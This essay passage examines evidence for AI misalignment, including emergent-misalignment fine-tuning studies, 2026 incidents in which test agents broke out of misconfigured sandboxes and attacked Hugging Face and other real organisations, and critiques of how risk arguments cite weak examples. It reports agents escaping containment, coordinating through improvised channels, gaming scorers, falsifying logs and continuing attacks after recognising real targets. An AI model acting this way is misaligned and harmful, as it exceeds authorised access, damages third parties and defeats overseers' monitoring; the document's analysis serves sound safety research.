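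The evidence for a rival goal is weaker. A model that wanted to harm people would presumably do so in more than 27.7% of its answers, unless it was also hiding its aim. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which of eight kinds they showed. They also cite a study in which training on insecure code led models mainly to seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led them to make directly harmful recommendations. A single harmful goal would not explain all of these differences. However, Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

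In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, retraining on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tried up to 10,000 such examples on GPT-4o and found that the model did much better on standard tests but still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. This looks more like a habit triggered by familiar cues than a goal the model pursues wherever it can.

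It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. They recommend mixing in harmless data.

This work mostly doesn't test the criterion about adapting over several steps, because it usually measures a judge's score for a written answer. Sabotaging oversight comes closest to meeting that criterion, since avoiding oversight would help an agent achieve almost any unintended goal. For the same reason, a rise in sabotage doesn't show which goal, if any, the model has. A better experiment would be to give the fine-tuned model a long task, block its first harmful route, and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

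## When an agent breaks out of a misconfigured test, what failed?

OpenAI ran something close to that experiment by accident in July 2026. On 5 July, it discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken control of an internal service. It closed the routes they had used and restarted its tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents found another way onto the internet. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

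Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, which it attributed partly to a misconfiguration. A misconfiguration can explain how an agent gained access, but not what the task rewarded, what the agent pursued or what monitoring missed. These need separate explanations because, as in the Uber crash, several things went wrong at once and no single fix addresses them all.

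### The task and the sandbox

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. They investigated for METR, partly at OpenAI's offices.

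In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it meant each agent to run in its own sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. The agents could all install software through the same internal package service. OpenAI also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most the models could do.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own commands on production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated on METR's coding tasks.

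How common this behaviour appears depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Those 533 were not a representative sample, because most agents that reached the board were already looking for a way to cheat.

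### How the agents got out

The agents in OpenAI's test reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible online, and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

Still, OpenAI's design made the escape easier. All the agents depended on one service, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, was not designed to stop users from communicating. A separate service for each sandbox, with no route to the outside, would have prevented the attack, so by the repair test the access was an engineering error.

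The number of agents made this fault more serious. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. Among 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one will succeed, and on average two will. OpenAI would then have about two escapes to deal with if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, every agent that reads how another got out can follow.

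But repairing access alone was not enough in early July. OpenAI rebuilt the package service, removed a shared credential and blocked the weak points it knew about, and new agents then found different ones. Closing a gap stops agents from using it, but they may keep searching for others.

### What the score rewarded

The instructions allowed agents to get the flag only by attacking the target, but OpenAI's score did not depend on how they got it. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without an attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have earned a perfect score by submitting those flags.

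The agents held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a second program to examine their work and disqualify them. Much of their effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into defeating this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

The score was a proxy objective, because OpenAI used "submitted the right flag" in place of "exploited the specified weakness". But this loophole did not cause the attack. The agents assumed that the missing check existed, so adding it would not have changed their reason to look for a way around it.

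Impossible tasks probably mattered more. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents probably worked longer on hard tasks, which may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. Even so, removing the impossible tasks would probably have removed most of the activity on the board.

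OpenAI also examined what it had rewarded in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating and the probing of off-limits systems both became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The training objective rewarded results even when agents obtained them in ways OpenAI did not want. This is a wrong objective, and repairing the sandbox would not fix it.

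### Answers, or the scorer?

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report describes agents trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed both. An AI system classified each agent's main motive, putting about 60% under the scorer and about 30% under solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail, but their interpretation makes better sense of the situation. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. They could already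 get the flag from the board, but they lacked a way to make it look legitimate.

This is much stronger evidence of a proxy goal than the tank detector or the Uber car could provide. The agents stayed competent, worked around obstacles for days, and behaved more as if they were pursuing a passing score than doing the task as OpenAI had set it. They also recognised the difference, and in a sample of transcripts they often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another refused to take part because the activity was malicious.

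But "get a passing score" doesn't predict everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others useful information. One did so with a very large budget remaining. An agent that pursued only its own score should have refused unless it thought that score was already lost, and several volunteers wrote that their own scores probably were lost.

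OpenAI says it had trained the models to collaborate through an official tool, and that they generalised this to improvised channels. Training then sometimes reinforced their use of these channels. This doesn't neatly fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires correct feedback in training. The habit may have begun as a generalisation from correct feedback, but incorrect feedback then strengthened it. OpenAI also says the message board took the models outside their usual training conditions, which would be a distribution shift. But it found that agents had used such channels in training, which weakens that explanation.

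### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI detected several signs of trouble before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the package service, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not recognise the message board's significance at the time.

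Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the breach as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. These two failures need different fixes. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But on 27 June the alert worked and the people who received it let the run continue, so a better detector would not have been enough that day. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role.

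The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and the two reports seem to disagree about whether they succeeded. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them, all in small tests that were easy to spot. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use records other than these transcripts. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a false record could mislead either.

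### One misconfiguration and three reactions

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler technical cause. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, left the test machines connected to the internet. In the prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It asked them to capture a flag, as in ExploitGym, but did not limit where they could look.

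Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

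All three models had the same kind of open connection, so the misconfiguration can't explain why only one stopped. A more accurate view of its situation might have stopped Mythos 5, which suggests a capability failure, but Opus 4.7 already had an accurate view and continued anyway. However, the models faced different scenarios, and Anthropic rightly warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

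Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This accurately describes how the models got access, since closing the connection would have prevented every breach, and Anthropic thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope probably would have too. It describes Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and carried on did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

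| Question | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| What made access possible? | Flaws in a shared service, and publicly visible credentials | An internet connection left open by mistake |
| What did the task reward? | The flag, by any route | The flag, with no method prescribed |
| What did the agents pursue? | A passing score, while often recognising that the attack was out of scope | The flag, mostly while treating real systems as simulated |
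| What did monitoring miss? | The significance of warnings from May onwards | The connection and the breaches, until a review in July |

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that breached a real system, or about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often a connected Claude attacks real organisations, because the review included every run that Anthropic thought could have reached the internet, not only those that did. The search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

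A test by the UK's AISI shows that agents can misbehave in this way even without a configuration mistake. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). Willison quotes AISI's statement that it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, and Willison found the result entirely unsurprising. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI has since begun adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model's choices.

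### Two models in the same simulation

Of those 19 actions, 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't rank the models from these totals without knowing how many runs each had. A fairer comparison would run two models on the same tasks in the same simulation, the same number of times. For example, it might find that a newer model completes an unrequested attack in 15 of 50 runs (30%) and an older model does so in 3 of 50 (6%).

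Both models were tested in the same simulation, so a fault in it can't by itself explain why one model's rate is five times the other's. Chance might explain some of the gap. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 10 to 38 percentage points, so we can be fairly confident about which model has the higher rate, but not about how much higher it is.

Even a precise gap would leave open whether the newer model was more willing to attack or merely better at it. The rate of completed attacks has two parts:

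P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If a newer model's attacks succeed in 30% of runs and an older model's in 6%, there are two possible explanations. Both models may have attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with the newer one always succeeding and the older one succeeding in a fifth of its attempts. Or both may have succeeded whenever they tried, with the newer one trying five times as often. The first explanation is a difference in capability, and the second is a difference in what the models pursue. Testers can distinguish them by also counting failed attempts.

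A model's actions along the way can also be evidence of willingness. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes independent tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software, created fake identities, and sometimes carried on after asking for permission and receiving no human approval. A model that asks for permission has at least produced the idea that it might need permission. The tests don't show how often another model would have done the same.

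A comparison in one simulation also would not give a rate for ordinary use, because a measured rate describes a model only in the environment where it was tested. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

### How incident records file a cause

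Public databases have to reduce these accounts to a few fields. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the system's task, but none for the cause. The entry's explanation, written by an AI system, attributes the breaches to a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. The task is listed as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were attacking systems.

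A researcher who counted causes from such entries would classify this one as a misconfiguration. The count would leave out Opus 4.7's decision to continue and any doubt about why it continued. The AI Incident Database similarly obscures doubt by listing the tank legend as an incident.

The NTSB's format is better at recording several causes. For the Uber crash, it named a probable cause and then listed contributing ones. But picking one probable cause still encourages readers to remember the inattentive operator and forget the braking rules. For AI agents, a record could instead answer each of the four questions separately and state how good the evidence is. The entry for Hugging Face might look like this:

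| Question | Status of the answer |
|---|---|
| Access | Well established, since evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face matched |
| Reward in the test | Established for the score, which checked only the flag |
| Reward in training | Reported by OpenAI from its own review |
| What the agents pursued | Inferred from transcripts, with some disagreement |
| Monitoring | Reported by OpenAI about its own staff |

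Training needs its own row because a test's score and the rewards used to train a model can fail independently. Investigators could also update a record like this as they learn more. They would have marked the July account of agents looking for answers as "disputed" in August, when Wijk and colleagues published.

### What public reports leave out

The training history is the hardest part for outsiders to check. METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded both questions. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other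 circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI redacted some details as intellectual property, including part of the research model's training background.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents sometimes took the attackers' point of view uncritically, and one summary didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out. The reported motives may therefore look more benign than they were.

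One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access". The comparison fits because the NTSB could publish the Uber car's log and its conclusions without Uber's permission. Anthropic moved some way towards this in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to Anthropic's own risk assessors'. They can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

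Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, under the older terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. But reviewers who see only a company's own report can't find an incident that the company missed, and Anthropic's first scan missed the one from January.

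## Does citing these cases together strengthen the argument for alignment risk?

Writers on AI risk can now add the attack on Hugging Face to a list that already includes the tank detector, the self-driving cars and the jailbreaks. Together, these cases support the claim that training does not settle how a system will behave in situations it didn't cover, but they give much less support to the claim that a capable system will pursue a goal its makers did not want. Because the list mixes evidence for both claims, readers can easily confuse the two.

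### The argument and its premises

The argument for alignment risk has four premises:

- *Coverage*: training settles a system's behaviour only on the cases it covers, so several different rules can fit the same training.
- *Mismatch*: the rule that training produces may differ from the one the makers wanted.
- *Competence*: where the rules differ, the system keeps its skills and uses them for the unintended aim.
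- *Persistence*: making the system more capable does not remove the mismatch, and lets it do more damage.

If all four are true, a more capable system may competently pursue something its makers did not want.

A wrong objective can produce a mismatch without any gap in coverage, as it did in the boat race.

| Case | Premises it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dietterich's insect classifier, which relied on bubbles | Coverage, mismatch | Competence, since a classifier takes no steps towards an aim |
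| Tank detector in fog | Coverage | Whether there is any mismatch |
| Uber's car | None that the published evidence establishes | Whether training caused the wrong labels |
| Jailbreaks | Coverage | Whether the model has a rival goal |
| Racing boat | Mismatch, competence | Coverage |
| CoinRun agent | Coverage, mismatch, competence | Persistence |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Mismatch, competence | Which training rewards led to it |

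No case in the table establishes persistence, because that requires comparing weaker systems with stronger ones.

More examples of a premise that most people already accept hardly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives coverage a probability of 95%, mismatch 80%, and competence and persistence 50% each, each given that the earlier premises are true. The probability that all four hold is then 19%. A dozen more examples of misled classifiers might raise the probability of coverage to 99%, and the total to 19.8%. One good experiment that raised the probability of competence to 60% would raise the total to 22.8%.

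### What the cases have in common

Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the tank story was about coverage and mismatch, and he used similar versions in his writing on global risks from AI. He presented it as an illustration of a fundamental problem in supervised learning and in AI as a whole. The story can be fictional and still illustrate that problem, because the arithmetic of the brightness detector is correct even if no army ever built one.

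Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew a similar lesson in 1992. They pointed out that when people have to continue a sequence in an intelligence test, more than one answer is always possible. For example, 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the last, but with 14 if the gaps grow by two each time. Most people choose 16 because they share a sense of what is simple. If a network outputs 14, we could say that it failed to generalise, or equally that it was following a different rule all along and we hadn't noticed.

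The Dreyfuses' point that the data leave open which rule a system learns applies equally to the cases involving photographs, refusals and coins. Their stronger conclusion, that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to generalise as people do, goes too far. Torralba and Efros's classifiers kept much of their performance when tested on a different collection of photographs from the one they were trained on.

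Shah and colleagues formalise this with two functions, f₁ and f₂, that both score well on the training data but give different answers on new data. Which one training finds depends on the learning method's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random numbers a model starts from. This description fits both classifiers and agents, and Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a strict subset of generalisation failures.

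Grouping the cases can also help engineers, because the same kind of fix often works for several of them. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step games. More varied training would also have fixed Dietterich's insect classifier.

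Language models provide similar evidence. Retraining a broadly misaligned model on harmless examples can leave bad behaviour that familiar prompts still trigger. *Conditional misalignment* found the same problem after mixing harmless data into the harmful data, and after inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. Once triggered, the misalignment was as broad as in untreated models.

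Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues from present failures to future ones. His examples are the racing boat and the false or offensive answers that ChatGPT gave in January 2023, not the tank detector or the car crashes. He counts a failure as misalignment if we can rule out a lack of capability, and gives three signs that capability wasn't lacking: the desired behaviour was no harder than what the system did, less capable systems sometimes behave better, and a small change to a language model's prompt can bring out the desired behaviour.

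Dung concludes from his two examples that misalignment is hard to predict and fix, is sometimes hard to detect, and is the default result of machine learning. He expects these problems to be worse in systems that surpass people in important fields. Such a system might understand how its makers train and monitor it, and behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

Dung's test doesn't fit all of his evidence. ChatGPT once insisted that 47 was larger than 64, which looks more like a capability failure than an alignment failure. Dung accepts that capability and alignment can't always be separated, and that his two kinds of example may not represent the rest.

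### One word for three kinds of failure

An argument contains an equivocation when a word changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. For example, "proxy" has three meanings in "The detector learned a proxy, the boat pursued a proxy, so a powerful AI may pursue a proxy." It refers first to a feature the detector used, then to an objective the boat's designers gave it, and finally to a goal the AI may have.

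Citing these cases together can greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Suppose each independent example of a proxy goal should double a reader's odds that capable systems tend to acquire such goals. Six examples would then multiply the odds by 64. If five of the six are proxy features or braking rules instead, the list should only double the odds.

Dung uses "goal" rather than "proxy", but in a similar way. He attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps people predict, understand or control it. He suggests that, by this standard, ChatGPT's goal is a mix of predicting text and pleasing its raters. He later argues that almost any final goal would give a powerful AI a reason to resist being switched off. That argument requires a goal the system plans around and protects, and ChatGPT's false answers don't show that it has one. Dung could reply that systems with goals, as he defines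 them, typically seek the same result in many situations and return to it after a disturbance. The boat fits that description fairly well, but a chatbot that makes up a fact does not.

A defender of the list could also say that the tank detector only needs to illustrate mismatch, because experiments such as CoinRun provide the evidence of competence. This reply is sound, but it means that the detector supports only a small part of the argument.

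### The trouble with weak examples

Weak examples also make the argument easy to dismiss. *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended*, a blog post by a writer who takes AI risk seriously, describes a 2017 panel in Brussels with the psychologist Steven Pinker. When the writer explained the danger, Pinker replied, "The way to avoid this is: don't build such stupid systems!" That reply sounds reasonable if the main examples are a legend and a car with a badly designed braking rule. A critic can reject both without considering an experiment like CoinRun.

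The post therefore drops the tank and husky stories and recommends real cases. In one, classifiers that seemed to judge gender from iris texture were heavily influenced by mascara. In another, from 2002, engineers used an evolutionary method to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal, and got a kind of radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer.

Real cases need checking too. The post also recommends the skin-cancer classifier that responded to purple ink, and says the classifier performed far worse without the ink. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is more cautious about this case, because ink is a real sign of a doctor's concern.

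Branwen's essay also contains a good reply to Pinker. Once people have seen a system exploit its reward, the flaw in the reward looks obvious, but their common sense makes it hard to see beforehand. In one example, a hobbyist attached a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering the bumper sensors. The machine learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

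Branwen thinks the tank story can also make people complacent about AI, because it makes neural networks look like toys that fail in visible and sometimes amusing ways. The Dreyfuses told it to show that networks lack human common sense. The story can be used as easily to argue that AI doesn't work as to argue that it is dangerous.

Treating different failures as one problem can also leave their real causes unfixed. In June 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. Google did not explain why, and Branwen suggests two possibilities. The training data may have included too few Black faces, in which case more photographs would help. Or the training may have penalised this mistake no more than any other, in which case the penalty needed changing. A team that called the problem "biased data" might never look at the penalty. Anyone who believed that Uber's car had learned to recognise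 people by crosswalks might have collected more photographs and left the car's factory emergency braking switched off.

Still, the Uber crash is relevant to AI risk because anyone who expects harm from misaligned systems also has to explain why people wouldn't catch the problem in time. Uber knew about jaywalkers, and OpenAI received warnings for weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both cases are worth citing as good evidence that organisations fail to act on known hazards.

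### Does biased data correct itself?

Branwen mainly objects that the tank story draws attention to the lesser danger. He argues that biased data tends to be a self-limiting problem, particularly in a system that keeps learning, because each mistake becomes a training example that contradicts the bias. A wrong reward becomes more harmful as the learning algorithm improves, and making the data more representative doesn't fix it. He supports this with reasoning and a long list of anecdotes, not measurements.

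Biased data gets corrected only if someone notices the mistakes it causes. Suppose the army takes the brightness detector into the field and photographs 1,000 scenes. Half contain tanks and half are bright, but brightness is unrelated to whether a scene contains a tank. The detector raises an alarm for all 500 bright photographs. Soldiers check each alarm and find that 250 are false. The engineers then add these 500 checked photographs to the original 1,000 training photographs and retrain the detector.

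A bright photograph is now a much less reliable sign of a tank, so the detector uses shape in bright photographs and is right 90% of the time. But nobody checked the 500 dull photographs, because they caused no alarms. Dull photographs in the training data still show empty ground 98% of the time, which outweighs the evidence from shape, so the retrained detector misses all 250 tanks under cloud. Its accuracy in the field rises from 50% to 70% and stays there however often the engineers repeat the process.

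The damage may also be permanent by the time a system learns from it. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent learned continuously, and the researchers never reset its surroundings. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost no points for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where the trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered.

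Branwen is right that this sort of feedback is unreliable when the reward is wrong, because the behaviour that scores best will look like success. But people can notice the problem from outside the training process. Within days of releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI began withdrawing it, although it had scored well on the company's measurements.

### Consistent errors and random ones

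To find out how errors change with capability, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the sign of a system that consistently pursues the wrong objective, and call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

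They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Difficulty alone could explain this, since models reason longer about hard questions. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On the science questions and the software repairs, the longer attempts were more inconsistent, although success rates were similar.

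Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but made less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

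Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the competence premise is less likely to hold for long, difficult tasks. Their results are evidence against assuming that a capable system must be coherent, but their measure has important limits.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a small model has 40 units of error from bias and 60 from variance, and a larger one has 10 and 30. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 60% for the small model. A few consistent errors could still do more harm than many random ones.

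A system can also be consistent without having a goal. The brightness detector, for example, always gives the same answer for the same photograph, so its error-incoherence is zero.

Finally, the measure can't detect cheating that satisfies the test. In the software task, an attempt has no error if its code passes all the tests, so a model that passed them through a loophole would count as perfect. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind. They split bias into two parts to show what could happen in tasks that do:

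bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

Suppose the makers want an answer of 10, but the training objective rewards 12. A weak learner averages 15 with a variance of 9, for a total squared error of 5² + 9 = 34. A perfect learner answers 12 every time, for an error of 2² = 4, with no variance. Hägele and colleagues worry that a wrong objective would come to dominate the error in this way as models improve, and they recommend more research on reward hacking. That largely agrees with Branwen. But the total error fell in this example, so a better learner doesn't always do worse with a wrong objective. It did do worse in the boat race, where a weaker agent might have missed the lagoon and finished the course.

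### Which failures grow with capability?

The evidence for the persistence premise differs from one kind of failure to another.

| Kind of failure | Likely change as capability rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Shrinks on a fixed task | Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and improved fastest on the hardest questions |
| Spurious correlation | Shrinks if the intended property becomes easier to detect | A newer image classifier used the horse where an older one used a watermark |
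| Gap in refusal training | Can appear with a new ability | GPT-4 complied with unusually formatted requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand |
| Wrong objective | Can grow | Theory, the boat race, and Gao and colleagues' work on reward models |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Can grow and then shrink | The tree-chopping agent |
| Engineering error | No direct link, but a capable agent may exploit it | The attack on Hugging Face |

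The tree-chopping agent shows that the relationship between capability and failure may not follow a single trend. The agent became destructive because it had become competent, then stopped being destructive as it learned more. Depending on which two points in its training were compared, greater capability could appear to cause the failure or to fix it.

Refusals may follow a similar pattern. Dung accepts that a more capable model could generalise better from people's feedback, which would reduce some misalignment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted unfamiliar attackers better than earlier models, which is consistent with this, but OpenAI had also put more work into the model's defences. FAR.AI's uneven results among leading models also suggest that capability isn't the only influence.

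When systems are given the wrong objective, Dung and Branwen both expect more capable ones to find more loopholes. GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating in METR's tests fits that expectation. But Sol's training and capability both differed from those of the other models METR had tested, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Dung also notes a commercial pressure in the other direction, since misaligned systems tend to be less useful and companies have less reason to deploy them.

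### How good is the evidence for misaligned behaviour?

Stories about current language models can also change as people retell them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

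Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, find similar faults in scheming research: anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated language. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Retellings of the husky classifier case similarly omit that its makers trained it badly on purpose.

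Control conditions could rule out more ordinary explanations. In some tests, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also tell it to shut down. An inconsistent response sounds alarming, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might respond in the same way to conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

Summerfield and colleagues don't reject all the evidence. In a study of chess-playing models, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accept this as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and those may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter methods because they take the risk seriously.

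Measured rates of misalignment can also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers from fine-tuned models and found rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge they used and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but innocuous material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were scored as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet-themed material. Domingues and colleagues had found almost no misalignment after training on ordinary harmless answers. Either the strangeness of the material or the scoring may explain the difference. If a study reported 10% misalignment after harmful training, and equally strange harmless training produced 6%, only four percentage points could be due to the harm in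 the data.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of a model's behaviour from evidence of that behaviour's effects and evidence of its causes. The CoinRun experiment provides causal evidence, because moving the coin in 2% of the training levels changed what the agent pursued. The attack on Hugging Face establishes the behaviour and a real harm, but its cause in training is less certain. Some of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints don't apply to the attack, because nobody wrote a sinister story for the agents to act out, and investigators counted about 700 attackers instead of quoting one striking transcript. However, there was no control group.

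Some people object that demanding better evidence could delay action until it is too late, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that evidence of behaviour alone can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They argue that it can be sensible to act on uncertain evidence, but not to describe it as settled. This is a good answer, and it also applies to lists of famous failures. A company can take precautions against goal misgeneralisation without claiming that the tank detector was an example of it.

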